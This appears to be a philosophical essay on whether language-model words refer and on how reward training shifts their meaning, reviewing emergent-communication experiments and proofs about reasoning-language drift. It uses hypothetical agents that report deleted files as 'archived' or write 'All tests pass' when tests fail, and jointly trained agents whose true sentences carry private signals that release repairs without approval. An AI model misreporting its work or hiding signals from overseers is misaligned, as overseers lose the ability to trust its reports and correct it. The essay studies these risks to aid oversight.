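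In Hilary Putnam's best-known thought experiment, Twin Earth is a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

In Tyler Burge's 1979 example, a word's meaning depends on the speaker's community instead of his surroundings. A patient who has had arthritis for years, and knows a good deal about it, tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis. Now suppose the same man, with the same body and the same experiences, had grown up where people also used "arthritis" for pains of that kind in the thigh. His remark would have been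 true, and "arthritis" would not have meant what it means to us.

An agent that writes "archived" for deleted files looks rather like Burge's patient, because it took the word from our community. If the comparison holds, the word has our meaning and the agent's reports are false. But the agent might not accept correction from someone who knows better, as the patient did. His accepting it is part of why it seems right to say that he was using the doctor's word.

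### Can a model join the chain?

Mandelkern and Linzen answer the argument that language models learn only from strings of symbols, and that no arrangement of symbols determines what it refers to. They reply that the strings have histories. If one sentence was enough for Luke to refer to Peano, it may be enough for a model that trained on the same sentence. Their decisive premise is that a speaker can refer to Peano without knowing anything in particular about him, as long as the speaker belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most people would accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber.

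Kripke also required that the person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very undemanding, since young children manage it, and they leave open whether a model could have one.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that they don't need the intention that keeps people's later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones. People need it because they are free to use the name differently, whereas developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts. Koch's whole argument depends on the claim that this design can replace the intention.

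Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls the strategy needlessly controversial, partly because models process words so differently from people. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that his claim concerns what developers built the models to do, not how the models do it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* raises a more serious objection. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which uses the books as data and has nothing to do with what their authors meant. The essay concludes that a model's names refer because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences. The comparison seems too strong, since what people wrote about Peano affects what a model writes about Peano, whereas the books' subject matter doesn't affect how anyone uses the count. Even this essay accepts that an accidental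 duplicate of a model, with no human texts in its history, would not produce truths.

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that history alone can't explain reference. Every sample of water that people ever named contained oxygen, so the history of "water" leads back to oxygen as well as to H₂O, and it can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't settle this either, because they count different things as water depending on whether they are filling a bath or running an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes.

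The best reply is that Ostertag's puzzle is about how our word "water" first came to refer to H₂O, whereas a model only has to borrow that reference. The reference was fixed long before anyone trained a model, and people who have never thought about oxygen borrow the word without difficulty. Ostertag would still object that borrowing requires an intention, as Kripke held. But he grants that a model's words could in principle refer if models had such intentions or if reference didn't require them, so the dispute again depends on Koch's premise.

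A model can borrow meaning from us only for words that came from us. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare a model's text to a copy, which can have meaning because the original did. But models also seem able to name things they have just made. An agent might call a temporary file "Bluebird", though nothing in the training texts links that name to the file. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that Lederman and Mahowald deal with new names by attributing intentions to the model where this best explains its behaviour. An overseer who finds "Bluebird" in a log has to work out what it refers to from how the agent uses it.

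### Consumers of a language

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that much of this debate has relied on theories of mental content when it should have used theories of linguistic content. Theories of mental content explain how a memory or a perception can be about something, and a model that has only learned to predict text probably fails their conditions. Theories of linguistic content explain how someone's words can be about something. Grindrod's argument depends on the premise that a speaker can rely on a language that already has meaning, and so has to meet much weaker conditions for their words to mean something.

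Grindrod borrows Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Aristotle's acquaintances were producers: they could recognise him and add to what people said about him. We are consumers, who can only use the information already in circulation, but we still refer to Aristotle. On Grindrod's account, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. This fits a chatbot better than an agent, because an agent that opens, moves and deletes a company's files works with the files themselves and can add information about them that nobody had written down.

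Many words belong to more than one practice, so something has to determine which practice a speaker is using. Evans thought it was the speaker's intention. Grindrod drops the requirement of intention and suggests the rest of the conversation could determine the practice instead.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a word has no meaning on any occasion unless the speaker has suitable intentions, which need not be conscious. They generalise from cases like this one. Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and would naturally take her to mean a baseball bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. They then argue that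 a model has no suitable intentions, because it learns to predict tokens and could have learned to predict amino acids in the same way.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) reject the key premise that meaning requires intention, for people as well as machines. Someone who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake, but the word they said is still "bat". In another example, a doctor points to Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours," not knowing that the patients have swapped rooms or that his watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives the medicine to the wrong patient at the wrong time, but can fairly claim to have followed the instruction, because the sentence didn't mean what the doctor had in mind.

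Stone and Stojnić hold that a word's identity depends on the process that selects it and on the history that connects it to earlier uses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model initially assigns "bat" the same vector whether the text is about an animal or sports equipment. However, later layers adjust the vector to fit the surrounding words, so the model can treat the two uses differently.

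Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the doctor did intend to speak English and instruct the nurse, and that an intention that misfires is still an intention. This is a fair reply, but it concedes that a sentence's meaning can differ from what its producer intended, which makes it less clear why a model's sentence needs an intention behind it. Their view also makes it awkward to criticise a model for saying something false. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which ChatGPT claimed to have read her essays, "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. The natural complaint is that these claims were false, which they couldn't be if they meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that we pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and give it an "ersatz meaning", and that the claims are false within that pretence.

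Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. If its members had written exactly the texts that we have written, a model trained on those texts would have exactly the same weights as ours and produce the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a model is not sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept the case and conclude instead, as Burge did, that the same internal workings can go with different meanings in different communities.

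Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, criticises theories on which a model's words refer to things only if the model has been trained with human feedback. If a model were already so good that this training changed nothing, then on these theories the trained copy's words would refer, but the words of an identical copy without the training would not. Søgaard thinks this is absurd, given how freely people copy models. The difference wouldn't matter to an overseer anyway, because both copies would write and do the same things.

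### How "Madagascar" changed its reference

Even if pretraining connects a model's words to ours, later training might break the connection. Evans showed in 1973 that reference can change without anyone deciding to change it. A slightly different form of "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He intended to use the name as the sailors did, so on Kripke's account it should still refer to the mainland, but it refers to the island.

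Evans explained this by proposing that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. Once travellers had visited the island and written about it, most of the information people associated with "Madagascar" came from the island. Polo's first use could have remained a simple mistake, but the events that followed changed the name's reference. Each of them has an equivalent for a model that has learned to write "All tests pass" whenever the code compiles.

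| What happened to "Madagascar" | The equivalent for "All tests pass" |
|---|---|
| People applied the name to the island and stopped applying it to the mainland | The model writes the phrase whenever the code compiles, even if a test fails |
| Most of what people said with the name came from the island | What the model writes and does next depends on whether the code compiles, not on the tests |
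| Better knowledge of the island corrected earlier mistakes | A compiler error makes the model withdraw the phrase, but a failed test does not |
| Other people learned the new use and relied on it | Other agents, later models or people adopt the new use |

A single model could meet the first three conditions, and its use of the phrase would then have changed systematically, but it would be misusing English, much as Burge's patient did before he saw the doctor. Meeting the last condition could create a new public meaning, at least within a group. Engineers elsewhere would keep using the phrase as before, just as "boot" means part of a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. Stone and Stojnić prefer to say that such a group has tacitly coined a new word with an old spelling. On that description, "All tests pass" keeps its meaning, and the group has started to use a different sentence that looks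 the same.

Whether reward training can do this to a model depends on what Koch means by "design". He says that developers design and fine-tune models to mimic human language as closely as possible. This describes pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples well, but not training in which a scorer checks only the outcome. Koch has a partial answer. He holds that once a speaker has learned a name with its usual reference, the name keeps that reference unless the speaker later forms a conflicting intention. Pretraining might therefore fix a name's reference permanently. But if training can stand in for an intention to preserve a word's use, it is hard to see why further training couldn't stand in for an intention to change it.

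Koch could say that a model's design is whatever its developers want it to do. No developer wants "tests" to have an unusual meaning, so the connection survives reward training, but it then shows little about what the training produced. Koch could instead say that the design is whatever the training actually strengthened. The connection would then be much more informative about the model, but it could break without any developer noticing.

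Grindrod also applies Ruth Millikan's theory to models, where it raises a similar question. For Millikan, a word's function is the effect that explains why people keep producing it. Each use of the word has that function because it descends from earlier uses, whatever the speaker is thinking. Grindrod argues that a model's words can belong to the same lineage. Reward training adds to that lineage, since the model now writes "All tests pass" partly because the phrase earned full marks when the code compiled. This needn't give the phrase a new function in reports to users, because Millikan's functions have to benefit hearers as well as speakers, and a user who approves a broken payroll program gains nothing. The phrase might acquire a new function between agents that all benefit from the new use.

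### A password is an ordinary word

Suppose a guard opens a gate for anyone who says "swordfish". The word still refers to a fish. A cook who walks past saying "We're having swordfish tonight" has said something true or false about dinner, but the guard opens the gate anyway. A dictionary gives the word's public meaning but not its effect on the guard.

Stone and Stojnić note that the scores used in training might favour certain words regardless of what they mean in context. For example, a user asks whether an error is in the tax table or the bank file, and adds that it is probably in the tax table. A model that has learned that "yes" gets approval might write, "Yes, it's the bank file." This "yes" has its English meaning, which is why it is out of place. But the model writes "yes" whether or not the user's suggestion is correct, so the word is no evidence that the user was right.

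A model's use of a whole sentence can also differ from ours. The table below compares a model that uses "All tests pass" in the ordinary way with one that has learned to write it whenever the code compiles.

| Situation | Is "All tests pass" true? | Ordinary model writes it | Retrained model writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code compiles and every test passes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The code compiles and a test fails | No | No | Yes |
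| The code does not compile | No | No | No |

The public meaning fixes the column about truth, which is the same for both models. It doesn't fix the last two columns, and those are what an overseer needs in order to learn anything from the sentence. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the tests pass 900 times, and the code compiles but fails a test 60 times. The retrained model writes the sentence 960 times, so the share of its reports that are true is

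900 / (900 + 60) ≈ 94%

On a harder project, the tests might pass only 300 times while the code compiles but fails a test 600 times. The share then falls to

300 / (300 + 600) ≈ 33%

The sentence means the same thing on both projects, and the model's habit is the same too. An overseer who knew only the meaning could not predict the fall.

Public meaning is still useful because it gives the overseer a standard that the model's developer cannot quietly change. When the payroll program fails, the user can say that the report was false, just as the nurse can say that she followed the doctor's instruction. The report would still be false if the developer explained afterwards that the model uses the phrase for code that compiles, since the user had no way to know this.

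### Is role in the model a kind of meaning?

An externalist may object that a sentence's role in the model isn't its meaning. Burge's patient and his doctor draw different conclusions from "arthritis" but still mean the same thing by it. On this view, a model's odd habits with "All tests pass" wouldn't change what the sentence means either. To call them a shift in meaning is to confuse what a sentence means with what causes someone to produce it.

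According to conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning comes from its role in a network of inferences. Piantadosi and Hill have argued that language models learn such networks from text. But Millière and Buckner point out that Ned Block, a leading proponent of the theory, was unsure whether a word's role is its content or only helps to determine it. The theory may also imply that any change in the network would change the meaning of every word in it.

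The disjunction problem from the third section also supports the objection. If "All tests pass" stood for whatever leads the model to write it, the model could never write it wrongly. Millière and Buckner describe how theories of representation avoid this by basing what a state represents on what it is supposed to respond to, given the history that selected it. Here the history is mixed, because people used the phrase to report that tests had passed, while the scorer rewarded it when the code compiled. So it seems that many of the roles a phrase can play are not meanings.

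An overseer can accept all of this and say, as with the false answers in the SmartVault, that the sentence keeps its ordinary meaning. But to decide whether to approve the repair, they still need to know when the model writes the phrase and what it does afterwards.

The problem remains even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the output has no meaning. They advise readers to choose the interpretation they can expect to learn the most from. For "All tests pass", that is presumably the ordinary English one. But how much an overseer learns from it depends on how often the tests fail when the model writes the phrase, which the overseer can find out only by observing the model's behaviour.

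## What happens to English when two agents are rewarded for understanding each other?

To find out whether training has changed how a model uses a word, an overseer needs to know what each message should have meant. Company logs seldom contain that information, but experimenters can get it from games. In 2019 and 2020, several groups taught neural networks to write English, then rewarded pairs of them in games where they had to complete a task by sending English messages. Every message was about a known sentence or picture, so the experimenters could check what the words had come to mean. The networks were tiny by current standards, so they are a poor guide to how often a modern system's words would change meaning.

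### Translating through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used a translation game. Agent A reads a French sentence and writes an English one. Agent B reads only the English and writes German. Both agents had already learned their half of the job from human translations of talks. The sentences in the game were captions of photographs, and the agents trained on the French and German versions without seeing the English ones. B learned to give the correct German sentence a higher probability, and A's reward was the logarithm of that probability:

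R = log p_B(German | English message)

The reward doesn't require the message to be English. If A writes an odd word and B learns which German word goes with it, both agents still earn the reward.

Lee and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

| Training in the game | English score | German score |
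|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| B only, with A frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, reward for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| The same, plus a reward for fluent English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| The same, plus rewards for fluency and for matching the photograph | 24.75 | 28.08 |

When only the German counted toward the reward, the German score rose by eight points and the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and kept repeating "table", but B still correctly wrote "mann" (man).

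A fall in BLEU doesn't prove that any word changed its meaning, because the score also drops for bad grammar and harmless synonyms. The best evidence of a changed meaning is the word "punk". The human English contained "child" in 35 captions, and one trained model wrote "punk" instead in 15 of them. Nothing in its training data linked the two words, so the new use must have arisen in the game. B had learned the new use too, since it translated "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" into correct German for a child sitting on a rock.

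Such a use could take hold if A happened to write "punk" in a sentence about a child. B would then train on the correct German sentence and form a weak link from "punk" to "Kind". The next time A wrote "punk" about a child, B would do slightly better, A would get slightly more reward, and the habit would grow stronger in both agents.

### Why fluency did not preserve meaning

An obvious remedy is to reward A for writing natural English. Lee and colleagues added a second term to the reward, where m is the message and p_LM is the probability that a separate language model, trained on human English, gives to it:

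R = log p_B(German | m) + β × log p_LM(m)

The number β sets how much fluency counts. A message that repeats "table" six times is improbable English, so the new term discourages it. But the term depends only on the message, not on the French sentence A had to translate. Once B translates "punk" as "Kind", "A punk is sitting on a rock" works as well in the game as "A child is sitting on a rock". The fluency term favours "child" only as far as it is the more common word. As an extreme case, Lee and colleagues imagine agents that use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion.

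Their word counts show the same weakness, since the fluency reward restored much of the grammar but little of the content. They checked how often A wrote a word when the human translation contained it. The reward raised this rate from 22% to 55% for "to", and from 57% to 72% for words such as "the". The rate barely changed for nouns, from 38% to 39%, and fell for adjectives, from 32% to 21%.

A third term rewarded A when a model trained on human captions could match the message to the right photograph. A picture of a child fits "child" better than "punk", whatever B has learned. With both this term and the fluency term, the rate for nouns rose to 43% and for verbs from 18% to 26%, and Lee and colleagues saw no more swaps like "punk". With the photograph term but not the fluency term, the English score was only 14.20.

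The pair with both constraints also produced the best German, so the broken English was not needed for better results. It looks more like a by-product of trial and error. However, the remedy can correct only words whose meaning a photograph can show, such as "child" or "black", and not words like "authorised".

### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested messages on people as well as on agents. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one of them, and a listener uses the description to pick the right scene. Both earn a reward if the listener succeeds. In the difficult pairs the two scenes are similar, and guessing gives a success rate of 0.50. Each speaker played with the listener it had trained with, and then with human listeners, who made 400 judgements per speaker.

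One speaker started with no English and invented a code from 100 arbitrary symbols. It scored 0.98 with its partner and 0.50 with people, who were guessing. Another speaker learned to write captions first, then went through reward training with no penalty for departing from normal language. It scored 0.82 with its partner and 0.62 with people. A captioning network of the same kind had scored 0.78 with people before reward training, so the reward had made the messages harder for people to understand. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original captions raised the score with people only to 0.69.

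Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of language drift:

- Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. One speaker described a scene as "it is camping camping", and went on repeating the word. A language model can detect this, because it gives such messages a low probability.
- Semantic drift is a loss of fit between the message's literal content and the picture. A speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for the ground. To measure this, the experimenters used the probability that a captioning model gives to the message when it has the picture as input.
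- Pragmatic drift is a difference between how a person interprets the message and how the speaker's partner does. Its rough measure is the partner's success rate minus the human one.

The "tree" example is weaker evidence than "punk". The "tree" speaker chose its messages from 20 candidates written by a captioning network that reward training had left unchanged. It may just have chosen a false caption that its partner responded well to, and one sentence doesn't show that it regularly used "tree" to mean the ground.

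### "Mike has a hat"

Pragmatic drift poses the hardest problem for an overseer because, in principle, it can occur in fluent, true sentences. To test whether it does, Lazaridou and colleagues allowed the speaker only to choose from the captions, up to five, that people had written for each picture. Every message was therefore good English and true of the right picture. Training could change which caption the speaker chose and, in two of the three versions, the networks that turn pictures into numbers.

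| Parts that reward training could change | Success with partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| The choice and the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| The choice and both agents' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

In all three versions, the listener was learning how to read captions. As more parts trained together, the listener did better and people did worse, going from four points ahead of it to eight points behind, although nobody had altered the captions.

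In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the correct one. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the pair had reached a pact that gave the sentence more than its English meaning. They guess that it may have meant that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the correct picture was the darker one, but they didn't establish what the extra signal was.

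A true sentence can carry such a signal because the speaker can choose among several true sentences. Choosing freely among five captions can convey up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and identifying one of two pictures takes only 1 bit. Suppose training has linked captions about hats with darker pictures. When the correct picture is the darker one, the speaker chooses a true caption that mentions the hat, and the listener picks the darker picture.

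How firm are the human results? Lazaridou and colleagues don't give a separate number of judgements for this test. If there were 400 for each version, as in their main comparison, the standard error of the difference between 0.92 and 0.88 is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 400 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 400) ≈ 0.021

The fall of 0.04 is about 1.9 standard errors. If people really did equally well with both speakers, a difference at least that large would turn up about 6% of the time, so the evidence for a decline in human success is only suggestive. The evidence for a gap between the partner's 0.96 and people's 0.88 is strong, because that gap is more than four standard errors. These standard errors account for chance in the human answers, but not for differences between training runs. People also did better with the final speaker than with captions chosen at random, which gave 0.81, so the speaker's choices were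 still useful to them after training.

Some of the partner's improvement may have nothing to do with a pact. In the last version, the listener's image network was also learning, and a listener that recognizes hats better will make fewer mistakes with ordinary captions. Better vision can't explain success with a caption that fits both pictures equally well, but a listener that guessed would also be right in half of those rounds. Counting the partner's successes on all such captions would show how much the pair relied on private signals. The test does show that true, human-written English can become more useful to a trained partner than to people. A pact is a likely explanation, but without that count nobody knows how many rounds depended on one.

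### Is a private convention a change of meaning?

"Mike has a hat" kept its public meaning throughout. The speaker used it only when Mike had a hat, so its truth conditions were the same as in ordinary English. "Punk", by contrast, made A's sentences false when read in the usual way. If meaning is just public meaning, only "punk" was a misuse of English.

But suppose the pair did use the sentence to pick out the darker picture. Then its role for the two agents had changed, and someone who knew only its English meaning couldn't predict what the listener would do. That counts as meaning shift, even though the new signal added to the old meaning and didn't replace it.

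People add to meanings like this all the time. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, give the example of telling a visitor to meet you on the eighth-floor patio of the computer science building. On the next visit you can just say "on the patio". The word "patio" still means the same thing, but the visitor knows from last time which one you mean. They trained a speaker model with 12 billion parameters to shorten its descriptions in this way during a game. When it described photographs to human listeners, its messages became 41% shorter over a game, while the listeners' success rose by about 16%.

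Those listeners could follow the convention because they had helped form it. Someone who later found the remark about the patio puzzling could look up the earlier conversation. But the convention behind "Mike has a hat" formed as the networks' weights changed over many rounds of training, and no message explained it. An overseer who read every caption would find only true descriptions of pictures.

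Agents don't seem to form pacts about wording merely by talking to each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5 agents described abstract shapes to each other over many rounds and succeeded in 95% of rounds. People who play this game settle on short names with their partners, but the GPT-5 agents kept writing long descriptions. Partners' wording also overlapped no more than the wording of agents from different pairs describing the same shape. The agents' weights didn't change during the game, so the result doesn't show that agents trained together would also avoid forming pacts.

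Suppose a developer trains two payroll agents jointly and rewards them for releasing repairs quickly. When the tests have passed, the first agent can report either "All tests pass" or "Every test passes". Training might lead the second agent to release the repair immediately after the first sentence but wait for approval after the second. An overseer could rerun the tests after every message, find every message true, and still not know why some repairs went out without approval. Requiring the agents to write true English sentences doesn't prevent this when they have more than one true sentence to choose from.

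Checking that the agents understand each other would not be enough either. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on shared events and letting them rely only on terms they apply alike. This would catch two agents whose uses of a word had diverged. But two agents that both used "punk" to mean "child" could pass unless the comparison included someone who used the word normally. One way to do that is to compare a partner's success with a human's.

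### Listeners that do not adapt

A private code needs a listener that learns it, so one remedy is to stop the listener from learning. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions, froze it, and used it only to reward the speaker. Success with people rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for the kind of speaker that had produced "the tent is in the tree", and from 0.69 to 0.75 for the reward-trained speaker with a penalty for leaving normal language. Both gains are about as uncertain as the fall from 0.92 to 0.88, and a third speaker's success fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.68.

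The choice of what to train made a bigger difference. Even with the frozen listener, the speaker that reached 0.75 did no better with people than a captioning network with no reward training. The two best speakers, at 0.86 and 0.87, kept the captioning network unchanged and learned only to choose among its sentences.

A speaker can also learn to exploit a frozen listener's weaknesses. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners!*, trained a speaker to describe coloured shapes, using rewards from a frozen listener and a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens. The speaker succeeded in 94% of new games with that listener, but in only 36% with other listeners trained on the same kind of game, where guessing gives 33%. Only about 1% of the tokens it used appear in normal descriptions of the shapes. The listener gave confident answers to nonsense unlike anything in its training,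 and the speaker learned which nonsense produced the right answers. A string that exploits one listener's weakness is less likely to work on 30, and when 30 separately trained listeners supplied the reward together, the gap narrowed and the share of normal tokens rose to 48%.

Larger models that begin with good English have done better. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter speaker using a listener model that predicts where a person would look after each word. The speaker's success rate with people rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, while its average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0. Speakers trained with a listener that doesn't predict gaze reached up to 86%, but wrote much longer descriptions. So reward from a model listener doesn't necessarily make messages worse for people, at least when the task is to point out something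 they can see.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let both agents adapt but repeatedly pass the language on to a new learner. In the translation game, the method works like this:

1. Copy the current French-to-English agent, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its partner on the game for a few thousand steps.
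3. Have the teacher translate many French sentences into English.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate those translations.
5. Let the student's partner adjust to the student, and begin again.

The brief imitation is the important step because a student with little training time learns regular patterns more easily than isolated oddities. It should therefore learn what makes the teacher successful without picking up many of the teacher's new quirks. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

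Before the game, these agents scored 29.39 for English and 15.68 for German. Ordinary training on the game raised the German score to 27.11 but cut the English score to 14.5. With seeded iterated learning, German reached 28.29 and English stayed at 29.4. Lu and colleagues also had a model use the English message to find the right photograph among 20. Its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.7% after ordinary training, but only to 21.7% after seeded iterated learning, so that method preserved the content of the English as well as its grammar.

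However, the content was not very good to begin with. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the original agent wrote "a man named after a rock man", and the one with seeded iterated learning wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". Rare words still drifted. In a small test, 22 volunteers who could see the French preferred the translations from seeded iterated learning to those from ordinary training 88% of the time. They preferred them to the original agent's 60% of the time, but there were so few comparisons that this second result could easily be chance.

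Imitation can preserve a wrong meaning. If the teacher always writes "punk" for "child", a student can learn that pattern as easily as the correct word. The method probably helps by interrupting a new use before it becomes consistent. In a simpler game where each word named one property of an object, Lu and colleagues saw one word gradually replace another during ordinary training, which suggests that there is time to interrupt. But the protection lasts only as long as the interruptions continue. When the researchers stopped the cycle partway through the translation game and went on with ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

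Another option is to keep mixing human translations into the training. This preserved the English about as well at first, but in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), the English score collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Around the same time, changes that would improve the German began to conflict with changes that would bring the English closer to the human translations. Giving the human data more weight only delayed the collapse and made the German worse. Using the human translations to train the teacher, and then having the student imitate the teacher as before, prevented the collapse.

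All these remedies act on the messages between a speaker and a separate listener. A model that writes a chain of thought is its own reader, so there is no second agent to freeze. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that the language of a single model's reasoning can drift too.

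## Does rewarding only correct answers let the language of reasoning drift?

A reasoning model reads its own chain of thought, so the same training changes both how it writes a word and how it reads it back. In October 2026, Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University published *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, with what they believe are the first formal proofs about how far such language can drift. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model for outcomes that a program can check. Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR sets no limit on language drift, that supervised fine-tuning does, and that any limit on drift reduces the reward. What these results imply about the meanings of words depends on how they measure drift.

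### Distance from human language

For a prompt x, let P(z, y | x) be the probability that a person would write the chain of thought z followed by the answer y. Let π(z, y | x) be the probability that the model would. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the two:

D(x) = Σ P(z, y | x) × ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

The sum covers every possible pair of z and y. Sullivan and Koller define the model's language drift as the average of this quantity over the prompts that people write:

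LD(π) = E[D(x)]

The measure is how much less likely the model is than people to produce the texts people would write. It is zero if the model writes everything exactly as often as people do. It is expressed in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Nobody can calculate P in practice, so the proofs treat it as unknown but fixed.

By this measure, a model that writes gibberish half the time can have less drift than one that always writes clear English. Suppose a model writes just as people do half the time and produces gibberish the other half. Each human text is then half as probable from the model as from people, so the drift is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A model that always gave the same clear explanation would have infinite drift, because people word their explanations in many ways and the model would give every other wording zero probability.

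### No limit, a finite limit, and a price

Sullivan and Koller represent a reward-training run as any sequence of versions of a model in which the expected reward never falls. The reward is 1 for the correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Their first theorem is that from any starting model π₀, such sequences can reach any amount of drift:

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

The proof uses an imaginary model π* that always writes the chain of thought people are least likely to write, and then the answer most likely to be correct. Mixing it with the starting model gives

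πₙ = [1 / (n + 1)] × π₀ + [n / (n + 1)] × π*

As n grows, the reward never falls, but the probability of nearly everything people would write shrinks towards zero, so the drift grows without limit.

This shows that reward training permits unlimited drift, but not that training would ever follow such a path, as Sullivan and Koller make clear. The proof would also work if π* always wrote the most ordinary chain of thought, since the model would still stop producing all the others. So infinite drift in this sense needn't involve any strange language. In practice, reward training seems to change rather little. *Sparse but Critical* finds that it shifts only a small fraction of a model's token probabilities, though a change to a single important phrase, such as "All tests pass", would also be a small fraction.

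The second theorem is about supervised fine-tuning, which Sullivan and Koller represent as a sequence of versions whose cross-entropy on the example texts never rises. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln π over those examples, so it is high when the model finds them improbable. They prove that there is a finite number γ, fixed by the starting model, the examples and human language, such that

LD(πₙ) ≤ γ

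In the simplest case, the examples are a perfect sample of human language, and cross-entropy equals the drift plus a constant. Drift then can't rise unless cross-entropy does. With other examples, the bound can be much looser. If the examples call deleted files "archived", a model that imitates them will learn to do the same, and the theorem guarantees only that the resulting drift is finite.

The third theorem is that for every limit ε on drift, there is a looser limit δ that allows a higher reward:

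max R(π) over LD(π) ≤ δ > max R(π) over LD(π) ≤ ε

Here R is the expected reward. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so that model's drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this highest-reward model into the best model within the limit ε raises the reward. Since no model within the limit has a higher reward than the best one, the mixture must lie outside it.

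### Better answers after the same reasoning

The third theorem seems to imply that a model's reasoning has to become less readable as its answers improve. But the drift can come entirely from the answers. Suppose that people and a model all work out the price of some shoes by writing "2 × 3 = 6 pairs, so the cost is 6 × 60", and then give a total. People are careless and get it right with probability 0.6, while the model gets it right with probability 0.999. The reasoning is identical, so only the answers contribute. Counting all wrong answers together,

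D = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.999) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.001) ≈ 2.1 nats

If further training raises the model's accuracy to 0.999999, the result is

D = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.999999) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.000001) ≈ 4.9 nats

The drift has more than doubled without any change to the reasoning, because the model makes fewer mistakes at the end. Even at the lower accuracy, its drift is three times that of the model that writes gibberish half the time.

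The example also shows that the loss of accuracy in the third theorem can be tiny. A developer who limited drift to 2.1 nats here would lose at most a tenth of a percentage point. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steeply reward rises with drift on real tasks, and that some tasks may need very little drift.

They also anticipate the objection about fixed reasoning, and grant that the divergence can come from the answers alone, but maintain that this is still language drift. On a task so hard that people usually reason their way to a wrong answer, a model might keep writing the same faulty reasoning but follow it with correct answers. They argue that the model's interpretation of that reasoning must then have moved far from the original meaning.

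This doesn't apply to the shoes, where the reasoning was right and supports the correct total. Even on a hard task, the model might work out the answer without using the text. The chain of thought would then be unfaithful, but its words needn't mean anything new. Or the model might stop copying people's mistakes and write correct reasoning in plain English. That would count as a large drift because people seldom write such reasoning, but they could still understand it. So their reply describes one way that meaning could shift, but the theorem doesn't prove that it has to.

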